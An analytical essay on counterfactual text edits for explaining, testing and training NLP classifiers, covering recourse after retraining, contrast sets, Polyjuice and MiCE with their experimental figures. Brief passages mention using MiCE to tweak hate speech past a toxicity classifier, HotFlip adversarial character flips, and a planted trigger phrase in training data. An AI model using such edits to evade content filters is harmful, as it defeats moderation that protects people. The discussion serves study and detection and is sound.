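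A favorable prediction is less likely to hold after retraining when the new model also learns from people who followed the advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) describe applicants who use software to add daily contributions to their GitHub profiles. Once enough applicants do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may give activity no weight. A master's degree, by contrast, still teaches people something even when many applicants earn one.

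Their theorem shows that advice keeps its value if, once an employer knows an applicant's new features, knowing what advice the applicant followed adds no information about whether the applicant is qualified. Automated GitHub activity fails this condition, because a busy profile is weaker evidence of skill if the applicant was following advice to look busy. In their experiments, ordinary counterfactuals often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused advice remained valid across a wide range of simulated settings.

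*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also studies retraining and includes a version in which advice must achieve a set improvement, but "improvement" there means a rise in the model's predicted score rather than a better real outcome. This meaning is closer to what König and colleagues call acceptance.

The main obstacle to ICR is the causal knowledge it requires. The 2022 experiments assume that this knowledge is correct, and König and colleagues concede that causal models are rarely available in practice. A bank with a wrong causal model could advise applicants to take expensive steps that don't help.

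Advice on how to improve is of little use to people who want to challenge a decision rather than adapt to it. König and colleagues imagine someone turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. The useful explanation is that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they came from a different country. The person cannot change their country of origin, and changing it would not affect their real risk, which is why they object to the decision. Here the prediction must change while the true label stays the same, as in debugging.

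### Reusing explanations as training data

Anyone who adds an edited input to a training set should give it its gold label, whether or not the edit changes the current model's prediction. Training on the glowing review with a score of 4/10 teaches the classifier to rely on the score over the text if the review is labelled negative, and to ignore the score if it is labelled positive.

Ross and colleagues warn that using MiCE edits directly as training data could make models less robust and more biased. The edits expose a model's flaws, so they may repeat the misleading patterns that caused those flaws. The risk is greatest if a program automatically gives every edit its target label. When an edit to a correctly classified input changes the prediction but not the true label, the program gives it the same wrong label that the classifier predicts.

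In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) nevertheless improved classifiers with edits from iFlip, their method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a text. They trained classifiers on the original data with and without the edits. The table gives accuracy with edits by OLMo2-7B, the smallest of their three language models. The ranges cover the different kinds of feedback the language model received.

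| Test | Without edits | With iFlip edits | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9% | 87.9–93.1% | 92.7% |
| Film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment | 50.1% | 71.1–90.9% | 91.3% |
| News topics | 66.9% | 77.9–81.8% | not available |
| Inference between two sentences, first sentence edited for training | 40.9% | 37.4–40.4% | 42.3% |
| Inference between two sentences, second sentence edited for training | 40.9% | 37.5–44.1% | 58.4% |

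The gains on film reviews and news are large, and more data alone can't explain them. When Wang and colleagues used edits from a rival method, CGG, accuracy on film reviews fell to 61.4%. But iFlip's edits to the first sentence of an inference problem also lowered accuracy. The news classifier's score on BBC articles, which were not in its training data, fell from 62.8% to between 42.5% and 48.6%. With edits by a larger language model, LLaMA3.3-70B, it scored between 57.3% and 69.5% on the same articles.

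These results are a weak test of the warning from Ross and colleagues. On film reviews, OLMo2-7B averaged only 0.13 rounds of revision, so nearly every edit was its first draft and the explained model had little chance to influence it. Such drafts probably changed the sentiment as a person's edits would. The edits that did harm, those to the first sentence of an inference problem, averaged 2.2 rounds.

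That fits the warning, but the news edits took about 1.5 rounds and still helped on the main test. Inference problems are also harder to edit correctly, so wrong labels could have caused the damage even if the edits exposed no particular flaw. A better test would have people label the edits and compare training on those labels with training on the target labels.

### Testing robustness

Someone testing a model first decides whether the gold label should change, then checks the prediction. In a contrast set, the gold label changes, and a good model's prediction changes with it. In a test with synonyms or spelling mistakes, the gold label stays the same, and so should the prediction. A model should be tested both ways, because training it to pass one test can make it worse at the other, as Chen and colleagues found with synonyms and antonyms.

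The tester should not select edits by whether they flip the prediction. Suppose a two-class model is right about all the originals, and the tester keeps only the edits that change its answer. The model would then pass every item in the contrast set and fail every item in the synonym test, however good or bad it was. An adversarial attack also searches for edits that flip the prediction, but its result is a fair measure if the attacker reports the share of all inputs for which the search succeeded.

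A real attacker also needs the gold label to stay the same. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to alter hate speech slightly until a toxicity classifier no longer flags it. If the edit also removed the hatred, the attack would fail.

The last column of the table names a shortcoming that each use can tolerate.

| Use | Prediction | Gold label | Acceptable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
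| Explaining a correct prediction | Must change | May change or stay | The edit is unrealistic or fools the model |
| Explaining an error | Must change, usually to the gold label | Should usually stay | The edited text reads oddly |
| Teaching users how a model behaves | Must change | May change or stay | The example is unlike the training data |
| Challenging a decision | Must change | Should stay | Nobody could act on the edit |
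| Advising someone after a refusal | Should change as a result of real improvement | Must change | The advice costs more than the smallest edit and reveals little about the model |
| Making training data | May change or stay | May change or stay, but the added label must match it | The current model already gets the edit right |
| Testing whether a model notices real changes | Left open, because it is the test result | Must change | The edit is larger than necessary |
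| Testing whether a model ignores irrelevant changes | Left open, because it is the test result | Must stay | The edit exposes no error |

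## Proposing edits without the model and selecting them afterwards

Testing whether a model detects real changes requires edits that alter the gold label, and people can write these edits without knowing anything about the model.

### Edits written by people

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a test's creators build a contrast set by listing the abilities the test should measure, sampling some of its items, and editing each one slightly so that the correct answer changes. They made contrast sets for ten datasets. In one, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. If a true sentence says that two chow dogs are face to face, changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes it false. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but edits to a test of grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each.

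The editors worked without a model, and Gardner and colleagues advise against even watching a model's answers while editing.

BERT labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly, but only 84.2% of the edited ones. On the photographs, a model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every version right for only 30.1% of items. People scored about 94% on both the original and edited reviews, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. On one reading test, however, people's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4. A low score on a contrast set shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a high score does not prove the boundary correct, because nobody can write every possible edit.

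Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar edits for training. They paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Other workers edited pairs of sentences from an inference task. In pilot tests, revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence about four. The study cost $10,778.14, which covered payments of $0.65 per revision and the checking of the inference pairs.

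A linear classifier trained on 1,700 of the original reviews scored 80% on other originals but 51% on revised ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to treat words such as "romantic" and "horror" as signs of sentiment. The editors had no reason to change those words, so the words appeared under both labels in the combined data and stopped predicting either.

A model can learn from such data only about the features that the editors happened to change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a sentence about two children eating. Changing "eating" to "drinking" reverses the label, and so does changing "two" to "three", but a classifier trained only on the first edit may learn to rely only on verbs. They trained a model on inference edits that insert words, and it scored 79.3% on new insertions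 but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation edits.

Running a model on a contrast set can reveal something about the model, even though nobody used it to make the edits. Madsen and colleagues hold that contrast sets cannot explain a model because they are made without it, which is a little too strong. Gardner and colleagues ran contrast sets through a parser that had to decide what "with" refers to in phrases such as "demanded talks with great urgency". The parser was right about both versions of a sentence only 17.3% of the time, so it almost never changed its decision in response to the words after "with".

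That finding concerns the parser's general behaviour. Human edits are much less useful for explaining a single decision, because they are the same for every classifier and often change several things at once. One editor in the study by Kaushik and colleagues changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and also raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. If a classifier's prediction flips, nobody can tell whether it responded to the adjective or to the stars. The choice of which words to change also depends heavily on the editor. When two people revised the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed.

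Gardner and colleagues advised against automating label-changing edits because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models can now often do the task. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 inference edits and checked 10% of them by hand, which saved much work but left 2,700 gold labels unchecked.

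### How Polyjuice writes edits

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) proposes many edits of a sentence without reference to any classifier or task, and the user then selects the ones that suit their purpose.

The program is GPT-2, a language model that continues a text word by word, further trained on pairs of similar sentences. Each training example contains the original sentence, a control code that names the type of change, the edited sentence with gaps in it, and the words that fill the gaps. For "It is great for kids", the code might be "negation" and the sentence with gaps "It is ___ great for ___", filled by "not" and "children". After training, a user can supply only the original sentence and let the program generate the rest, or can also specify the code and the position of the gaps.

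| Control code | What changes | A possible edit of "A dog is embraced by the woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation appears or disappears | "A dog is not embraced by the woman" |
| Quantifier | A number or amount | "Three dogs are embraced by the woman" |
| Shuffle | Phrases move or swap places | "A woman is embraced by the dog" |
| Lexical | One word or noun phrase, with the grammar intact | "A dog is attacked by the woman" |
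| Resemantic | A short phrase | "A dog is wrapped in a blanket" |
| Insert | A short phrase is new | "A dog is embraced by the little woman" |
| Delete | A short phrase is gone | "A dog is embraced" |
| Restructure | The grammatical structure | "A dog is hugging the woman" |

The training set has 186,451 pairs. About 14% come from contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data, and the rest come from sources such as paraphrase collections and sentences with swapped words. Some codes have few examples, with about 5% of pairs showing negation and 2% a change of quantifier. The codes also do not always produce the requested edit. When Wu and colleagues asked for a negation, at least one of the program's top three edits contained one in 47% of cases, compared with 5% for a version trained without codes.

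Some combinations of codes and gaps produce nonsense, so a filter uses GPT-2 to estimate the log-probability of each edit and its original, and discards the edit if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower. If these are natural logarithms, an edit can be about 22,000 times less probable than the original and still pass. Wu and colleagues kept the filter loose because a strict one would also remove fluent but surprising edits. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the edits, depending on the task, were probably written by native speakers.

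*TIGTEC* (2023), which describes a rival method, objects that Polyjuice needs existing counterfactual pairs to learn from and that many tasks have none. This is only partly right, because Polyjuice still produced usable edits for recognising duplicate questions when Wu and colleagues left out the available training pairs for that task. But its general training has a drawback. In a pilot study on duplicate questions and inference, randomly chosen edits were no better as training data than the same number of ordinary examples. The researchers suspected that the program lacked the knowledge to find the important changes, so they chose which words it should replace, such as prepositions. This could turn "His surfboard is beneath him" into "His surfboard is next to him".

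To make contrast sets, Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers for the gold label of each edit and discarded the 40% to 63% of edits that had not changed the label. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.9% on the remaining edits, a drop similar to the one Gardner and colleagues found with expert edits. Labelling an inference edit took about 36 seconds, including the time lost to rejected work. Wu and colleagues compare this with two minutes for writing one, and so claim 70% less effort. Compared with the four minutes that Kaushik and colleagues report from their pilot tests, the reduction would be 85%.

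### Selecting edits that contradict the feature attributions

When edits are used as explanations, the model being explained is first used to select them. Wu and colleagues start by running SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates each word's importance by masking words and observing how the prediction changes. SHAP can mislead because a sentence with a masked word is unnatural, and the model may respond differently to a real replacement. Wu and colleagues therefore look for the edits whose effect differs most from what SHAP implies.

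Write s(t) for the SHAP importance of word t, and p(x) for the probability that the model gives its prediction. Suppose that n of the proposed edits change t, and that an edit x′ changes k(x′) words in total. The actual effect of changing t is then

actual(t) = [s(t) + Σ |p(x) − p(x′)| / k(x′)] / (n + 1)

where the sum runs over the n edits. Dividing by k(x′) shares the effect of an edit among the words it changes. The surprise is actual(t) − s(t). It is large and positive when SHAP rates a word as unimportant but replacing it changes the prediction a lot, and negative when SHAP rates a word as important but replacing it changes little.

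The method picks the word with the highest surprise and the word with the lowest, and shows the most extreme edit of each. For the word with the highest surprise, this is the edit whose change in probability most exceeds the total SHAP importance of the altered words.

For example, suppose a word has an importance of 0.05, and three edits that replace only that word change the probability by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The actual effect is (0.05 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.46, and the surprise is 0.41. If another word has an importance of 0.28 but its three edits change the probability by only 0.02 each, its actual effect is 0.085 and its surprise is about −0.2. The method would select an edit of each word.

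Averaging prevents a single odd result from dominating, but it can also hide a real peculiarity. If ten edits replace a word whose importance is 0.05, and one changes the probability by 0.9 while the others change it by 0.02, the surprise falls to 0.05. Another word would probably be selected instead, and the user would not see the replacement that changed the probability by 0.9.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with two questions about how to help a friend with depression. A model classified the questions as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. Replacing "friend" with "woman" in one question flipped the prediction, even though SHAP gave "friend" little weight. The prediction did not change when "in depression", which SHAP weighted highly, was replaced with "suicidal". It also stayed the same when "help" was replaced with "find", although this changes the question's meaning from helping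 a depressed friend to finding one.

The "find" edit therefore exposes an error, but the "woman" edit may not, because advice on helping a woman is not necessarily advice on helping a friend, so the new prediction could be correct. The selection rule cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't use a gold label. By design, it selects both the edits that change the prediction most, adjusted for SHAP, and edits that leave the prediction unchanged. Madsen and colleagues mention only the first group when they describe the rule.

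### The user study

Wu and colleagues tested whether the selected edits contain anything that users don't already know. They recruited 13 graduate students with experience in explaining models and had them study the duplicate-question classifier. In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the prediction and the SHAP weights, and could then write up to ten edits and see the model's response to each. They wrote six on average. Finally, they predicted the model's answer on six new edits, of which two came from each of three sources:

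- edits selected from Polyjuice's proposals by the surprise rule
- edits chosen at random from Polyjuice's proposals
- edits by two other graduate students, who had access to the model and tried to write edits that would be surprising given the SHAP weights.

Participants misjudged 45% ± 6% of the edits selected by the surprise rule, the highest error rate of the three. Guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50%. The experts' edits also misled participants often, but writing them for 20 originals took 1.5 to 2 hours. They also seemed less natural to an independent rater, who thought that a native speaker would probably have written 85% of them, compared with 95% of the edits selected by the rule.

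The participants' own edits help explain the errors. Of these edits, 84% changed words that SHAP ranked in the top 15%, so participants learned little about other words. They also generalised too readily. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", saw the prediction change to non-duplicate, and wrongly expected "find" to have the same effect.

The study is good evidence that SHAP and some experimenting leave users with false beliefs about a model, and that a program can easily find edits that expose them. The high error rate is weaker evidence that the method works well, because the rule selects edits that contradict SHAP and the participants had just seen the SHAP weights. The study does not show that the edits would improve anyone's understanding, since participants made no predictions after learning the answers. Edits chosen for being unusual could make a user worse at predicting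 ordinary cases.

Measuring an explanation's benefit requires testing users before and after they see it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design for explanations that language models write about their own answers. In one condition, GPT-3.5 acted as the user, and its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 71.2% once it had the explanation. But the whole gain came from answering more often. GPT-3.5 made a prediction for 94.0% of the questions, up from 62.3%, and the predictions it made were slightly less accurate than before.

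*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that when language models write test edits without constraints, the edits are often irrelevant or unlike real data. It also warns that if an edit is far from the original, it tests what people know about the model's general knowledge rather than what they learned from the explanation. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by checking that all three groups of edits stayed close to the originals.

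### What the generator never proposes

Madsen and colleagues doubt that Polyjuice's explanations are faithful, because Polyjuice generates edits without the explained model and uses it only to filter them. A filter such as the surprise rule can make an explanation depend on the model, but it can only select from the edits the generator proposed.

If each proposal has a probability q of touching a particular quirk of the model, and the proposals are independent, then the chance that at least one of n proposals touches it is

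1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 touches the quirk. Fifteen proposals then have about a 1.5% chance of including one that does. A 50% chance takes 693 proposals, and a 95% chance takes nearly 3,000. These figures are optimistic because a generator tends to repeat itself, and a repeated proposal adds nothing.

Researchers who use Polyjuice this way work with far fewer candidates. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes generating 16 candidates for each text, filtering and ranking them, and keeping the best. If none was valid, the researchers ran Polyjuice again, up to five more times. Even all six batches, 96 candidates in total, would find the one-in-1,000 quirk only about 9% of the time.

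For some quirks, q is effectively zero. HotFlip fooled a news classifier by changing "mood" to "mooP". Polyjuice learned from real sentences and would hardly ever propose that edit, and if it did, the fluency filter might well remove it. Missing such edits matters little to someone interested in ordinary text, but natural edits can also be rare. MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 is fluent, yet a generator without information about what the classifier relies on is unlikely to change only the score.

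McAleese and Keane measured a flip rate for Polyjuice of only 35% on film reviews and 39% on their harder question-answering task. This seems to support the objection, but they appear to have tested single edits without a selection step. If each proposal had an independent 35% chance of flipping the prediction, 15 proposals would almost always include a flip. Real proposals are not independent, because no edit flips the prediction for some sentences, but filtering still finds some flip much more easily than it finds the one that reveals a rare quirk. Flip rates also vary by task. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), Polyjuice did better on sentence inference than every language model prompted for edits, including GPT-4o.

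A broader generator helps by making the edits more varied. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, scored the variety of edits to yes-or-no questions at 72.9 for a mixture from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 43.6 for Polyjuice. But more variety does not necessarily make a particular quirk more likely to turn up, because the proposals are spread over more possibilities. Aiming the edits can help much more. If a gap in the right place raises each proposal's chance of finding the quirk from one in 1,000 to one in 20, then 15 proposals will find it 54% of the time. The user has to know where to put the gap, though the explained model's gradients can help with that.

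### Edits that leave the prediction unchanged

Wu and colleagues reply that a search for flips discards every edit that leaves the prediction unchanged, even when the prediction should have changed. Their inference classifier correctly predicted that a sentence about a boy and a girl looking in a shop window implies that two kids are looking in it. The prediction stayed the same when they replaced "two" with "three", so a search for flips would discard this edit even though it reveals an error.

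The error recurred in similar cases. Wu and colleagues collected sentence pairs in which the second sentence contained a number and followed from the first, then changed that number. They expected the classifier's answer to change every time, but it changed in only 64.7% of these cases, and in only 30.2% of those where the first sentence did not state the number outright. The classifier had apparently learned to compare numerals rather than to count.

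Generating many edits also helps to separate a general pattern from an accident. In another example, the first sentence describes a woman holding a baby by a window, and the second describes her looking out of it. The classifier correctly answered that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. When the second sentence was edited to say that she "isn't" looking out, the answer changed to contradiction, but with "is not" the answer stayed the same. A user who saw only these two edits might conclude that the classifier treats contractions differently from full forms.

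Wu and colleagues then generated negations for 895 cases that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. The answer changed to contradiction about 43% of the time with either form, so the difference in the first example was not typical. Replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" changed the answer 92.8% of the time. The researchers did not establish the gold label of every edit, so some of those changes may be correct, but the pattern is strong enough to be worth investigating.

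These examples are a good reason not to search for flips alone. They do not refute the arithmetic, because they all involve common changes, to numbers and negations, that Polyjuice has codes for or that the researchers chose to examine. They also do not show that the generator must ignore the model, since a search could use the model to find edits that reverse the meaning but leave the prediction unchanged, as attacks with antonyms do.

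*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) combines a broad set of proposals with feedback from the model. A generator proposes edits, and the program keeps some that nearly always flip the target model's answer and some that almost never do. It then sends up to two of each back to the generator, along with what the target model did, and prompts it for a very similar edit with the opposite result. Comparing an edit that flips the answer with a near-copy that doesn't can show which detail made the difference. The first proposals can still miss a quirk entirely, but the later ones start from the model's observed behaviour.

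## Letting the model decide where to edit

MiCE uses the explained model's gradients to choose which words to replace. A separate language model writes the replacements, and MiCE then uses the explained model's predictions to choose which versions to keep. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this family of methods "identify-and-then-generate". Madsen and colleagues cite MiCE as an example of how a search can follow the model and still aim for a different gold label. Whether the search reaches that label depends on which steps use the explained model and which use knowledge of what the labels mean.

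### How MiCE makes an edit

Ross and colleagues published MiCE in December 2020 and used it to explain three classifiers, all built on RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT. The first judges the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, with a test accuracy of 95.9%. The second sorts newsgroup posts into six topics (85.3%), and the third answers multiple-choice questions about a passage (84%).

The editor is T5-base, a language model that can fill a gap in a text with one or more words. MiCE first trains it on the classifier's training texts. It hides between 20% and 55% of the words in each text, puts the text's label in front, and trains T5 to restore the hidden words. From the label "positive" and "The acting is ___", for instance, T5 might learn that "superb" fits. The label can be the gold one or, if the user has no labelled data, the classifier's prediction.

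The program hides the words to which the classifier is most sensitive. For each word i it computes

aᵢ = ‖∂s/∂eᵢ‖₁

where s is the classifier's score for the label and eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the classifier. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. A high aᵢ means that a small change to the word's representation would move the score a lot. Because the signs disappear, it does not show whether the word counts for the label or against it.

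To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the input words to which the prediction is most sensitive and puts the target label in front of the text. Given "negative" and "The acting is ___", T5 might fill the blank with "dreadful". Madsen and colleagues describe this step as inverting the gold label, but the target is the classifier's second most probable label, which is the gold label when the classifier gets a film review wrong.

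A binary search sets how much of the text to mask, up to 55% of the words. If it starts in the middle, it masks 27.5% of the words, and T5 generates 15 versions. If any version flips the prediction, the search tries 13.75% next; otherwise it tries 41.25%. It continues this way for four steps. The final edit can change fewer words than were masked because T5 sometimes puts the original word back.

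If no edit flips the prediction, MiCE keeps the three versions to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target label, and edits those again. This beam search runs for up to three rounds and ends once a version receives the target label. If several versions do, Ross and colleagues report the smallest edit.

| Step | Part played by the explained model | Knowledge of what the labels mean |
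|---|---|---|
| Masking the training texts | Its gradients pick the words | Only what the model has learned |
| Training the editor | It supplies the labels if there are no gold ones | The editor learns which words go with which label |
| Masking the input | Its gradients pick the words | Only what the model has learned |
| Writing replacements | Its second choice is the target | The editor writes words that suit the target |
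| Adjusting the masked share | Its predictions move the share up or down | None |
| Ranking the versions | Its probability for the target sets the order | None |
| Stopping | A flipped prediction ends the search | None |

The gradients determine only where to edit, whereas in HotFlip they also determine the replacement. Because of its training, the editor is likely to produce a replacement that is fluent and typical of the target label.

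### What the ablations measure

Ross and colleagues tested the parts of MiCE by removing or changing them. The table gives the results for film reviews. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original.

| Version of MiCE | Predictions flipped | Edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, editor trained on predicted labels | 100% | 0.173 |
| Full method, editor trained on gold labels | 100% | 0.185 |
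| Random masks, predicted labels | 100% | 0.257 |
| Random masks, gold labels | 100% | 0.302 |
| Label given in training but not during the search | 99.9% | 0.327 |
| T5 without any further training | 99.5% | 0.360 |
| Label given during the search but not in training | 99.7% | 0.362 |
| No label at either stage | 99.4% | 0.369 |

Training the editor on gold labels instead of predicted ones makes little difference, and a classifier this accurate nearly always predicts the gold label anyway. On the reading questions, where the classifier correctly labeled only 89.9% of its own training examples, gold labels raised the flip rate from 91.5% to 94.5%. The difference might be larger with an inaccurate classifier, because the editor would learn from its mistakes.

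Leaving out the labels more than doubles the size of the edits. Providing them only in training or only during the search helps little, probably for different reasons. An editor trained without labels hasn't learned to use them during the search. An editor trained with labels but given none during the search has only the surrounding text to go on, and in a positive review that text makes more praise likely.

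Random masking also makes the edits larger, by about half with predicted labels. This comparison is weaker evidence that the gradients reflect the model's behaviour than Madsen and colleagues take it to be. Ross and colleagues describe random masking as a change to the editor's training, so the search itself may still have used gradients. Gradients from an accurate sentiment classifier also tend to pick out words that express sentiment. An editor trained to replace such words will write better replacements even if the gradients reveal little about the classifier's peculiarities.

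These changes barely affect the flip rate, which stays above 99% in every row even though the largest edits are twice the size of the smallest. The rate stays high because the search tries so many versions. The first round produces up to 4 × 15 = 60, and the two later rounds, which start from three texts, produce up to 180 each. That gives the search up to 420 chances to flip the prediction. If each of 420 versions had an independent 1% chance of flipping it, a search would succeed 98.5% of the time. Real versions resemble one another, which lowers this figure, but each round builds on the most promising ones, which raises it.

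A flip rate near 100% therefore shows that the search was long enough, and perhaps that the classifier's predictions were easy to change, but not that the guidance was good. The rate is more informative on harder tasks. For the reading questions, it fell from 91.5% to 79.9% with random masks and predicted labels, and the edits grew from 0.331 to 0.440. Papers still treat the flip rate as the main result. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of counterfactuals in several languages, describes it as the primary measure of whether counterfactuals work.

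The search is slow. One film review of average length, about 230 tokens (words or parts of words), took about 15 seconds, so Ross and colleagues tested 5,000 of the 25,000 available reviews. Processing even those one after another would take about 21 hours.

The computation required also keeps MiCE from guaranteeing that every change in an edit is necessary. Ross and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which no smaller subset of the changes would flip the prediction. An edit with ten changes has 1,022 smaller subsets to check. Undoing the changes one at a time would need only ten more predictions and would catch many of the unnecessary changes, though not all.

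### From one film rating to a pattern

One edit changes only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, in a review of a film set in the Second World War. The reviewer was impressed by the depth of the characters, found the acting outstanding and called the film fun.

Other edits also changed ratings, so Ross and colleagues looked for a pattern. They took the 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the text and compared how often it removed or inserted each token with how often that token appears in reviews generally. For example, if "8/10" made up 0.1% of the text but 2% of the removals, its ratio would be 20.

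When the target label was negative, four of the five tokens with the highest removal ratios were ratings: 10/10, 8/10, 7/10 and 9. The fifth was "enjoyable". The most over-represented insertions were "awful", "disappointed", "annoying", 1 and 4. When the target was positive, MiCE tended to remove 4/10 and 4 and to insert 10 and words such as "excellent". Ross and colleagues conclude that the classifier may rely on a review's score, if there is one, and ignore the rest of the text.

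The pattern is convincing evidence that ratings matter to this classifier, but it does not show how much they matter. Restricting the analysis to the smallest edits favours ratings, because a score is a single token while a reviewer's praise is usually spread over many. A more direct test would change only the score in every review that has one and count how often the predicted label flips.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a later test of this kind for such shortcuts, which removes a suspected feature from a text while trying to keep the gold label the same. One reviewer audited 100 of its edits to inference problems and online comments, and judged that 98 had removed the feature and 94 had kept the gold label. If the prediction changes after such an edit, a change in the gold label can rarely justify it.

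Ross and colleagues also planted a shortcut to see whether MiCE would find it. In a tenth of the training passages for the reading questions, they put the words "It is interesting to note that" before a sentence containing the correct answer. The resulting classifier matched the original's 84% accuracy, so the test score could not reveal the flaw.

In one passage, four siblings all go to the same university, and the classifier correctly answered "all". MiCE inserted a sentence that began with the planted phrase and stated that three of them got good marks there. The classifier then answered "three", although the passage still stated that all of them went. Feature attribution could not have exposed the phrase in the original passage, because it scores only words that are already in the text.

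The phrase appeared in 17.2% of MiCE's edits. That is encouraging, but Ross and colleagues give no figure for the clean classifier. They usually train the editor on the classifier's own training data. If they did so here, the phrase appeared next to correct answers thousands of times in the editor's training data, and the editor might have written it regardless of the classifier. Running the same editor with the clean classifier would show how much of the 17.2% came from the flaw.

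### Whether the gold label changes

MiCE does not guarantee that an edit will change the gold label. Putting the target label in front of the text makes a change more likely, because it prompts the editor to use words typical of the target class. But the search ends when the classifier's prediction changes, even if a reader would still give the text its original label, and the preference for small edits favours the smallest change that flips the prediction.

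The editor is also a poor substitute for a competent reader because it learns which words accompany a label. In film reviews, a score of 4/10 accompanies complaints, so the editor is likely to fill a gap in a "negative" review with 4/10, even when the rest is praise. The classifier learned the same association from the same reviews. When the editor and the classifier agree that a text has become negative, they may both be relying on the score.

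Ross and colleagues do not report how many edits changed the gold label, but their examples include some that did and some that did not. In a letter about a visit, "meet you at the train station" becomes "meet you at your home on foot", which plausibly changes the correct answer to how the guests will travel. In a newsgroup post asking for advice about Chicago, a baseball game becomes a "Christian immersion", which moves the post from recreation to religion.

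Another post tells the history of a New York stadium. MiCE changed its predicted category from recreation to the one that contains the atheism newsgroup by renaming one of the football teams "Atheists" throughout. Most readers would still call it a post about sport. Like the film rating example, this edit shows that the classifier relies on individual words.

Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in the contrast set of film reviews. Unlike MiCE, the human editors had to change the gold label. The comparison used the 76 reviews for which the human edit also flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, 0.149 for people and 0.179 for MiCE, but MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that people had changed.

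The figure is better for MiCE than it looks. A random edit of the same size would hit at most about 18% of those words. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, two editors overlapped in a quarter of all the places they changed, so each shared about 40% of their changes with the other, if both changed equally many. MiCE seems to fall between chance and a second human editor, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different edits.

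### Other ways to choose the place and the words

The original experiments compared MiCE only with versions of itself, as the overview in *CEval* (2024), a benchmark for counterfactual text, shows. Later researchers tested it against their own methods. In 2023, *TIGTEC* reported that MiCE flipped predictions at least as often as any other method tested but changed the original text a lot. The paper attributed the large changes to T5, which can fill a gap with text of a very different length and meaning.

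Three other methods also separate choosing where to edit from writing the new words, but they handle each step differently. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradients with a classifier that selects its own evidence. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) presents RELITC, which resembles MiCE but fills the gaps in a different order. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024, first posted in 2022) describes TCE-SEARCH, which uses no gradients and can try every word.

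| Method | Where to edit | What writes the words | Classifiers explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Gradients of the classifier | T5-base, given the target label | RoBERTa-large |
| CREST | Words that the classifier selects as evidence | T5-small, given the target label | A T5-small classifier that selects evidence |
| RELITC | A feature attribution, usually Integrated Gradients | BERT-base, given the target label | BERT-base, and RoBERTa-base for offensive tweets |
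| TCE-SEARCH | Every word, or one sentence at a time in long texts | DistilBERT tuned to the target class, and word lists | RoBERTa-large in the comparison with MiCE, otherwise mostly random forests |

CREST uses a rationaliser as its classifier. The rationaliser selects a limited share of the words and makes its prediction from those words alone. CREST then masks the selected words, and an editor trained on gold labels fills the gaps to match the target label. CREST needs less computation than MiCE because it doesn't run a binary search. The selected words are certain to matter to the rationaliser's prediction, because it uses no others. But someone who wanted to explain an existing classifier would have to train a rationaliser for the same task, and the counterfactuals would then explain the rationaliser rather than the existing classifier.

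Treviso and colleagues had a separate RoBERTa-base classifier judge whether each edit had the intended label. Since this is not the explained model, its verdict is closer to a gold flip rate than to a prediction flip rate. It labelled 98% of the original film reviews correctly. These are its results for the edited ones:

| Source of the edits | Edit size | Judged to have the intended label |
|---|---|---|
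| People | 0.14 | 93.4% |
| MiCE with binary search | 0.20 | 72.1% |
| CREST, 30% masked | 0.33 | 75.8% |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 0.39 | 76.8% |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 0.65 | 83.2% |
| CREST, 50% masked | 0.66 | 93.2% |

The 72.1% for MiCE is consistent with its perfect flip rate, which counts only the explained classifier's predictions. To make the comparison even, Treviso and colleagues also gave MiCE a T5-based classifier and switched off its filter for successful flips, so some of the failures may be edits that did not flip any prediction. The rest flipped one classifier's prediction but not another's.

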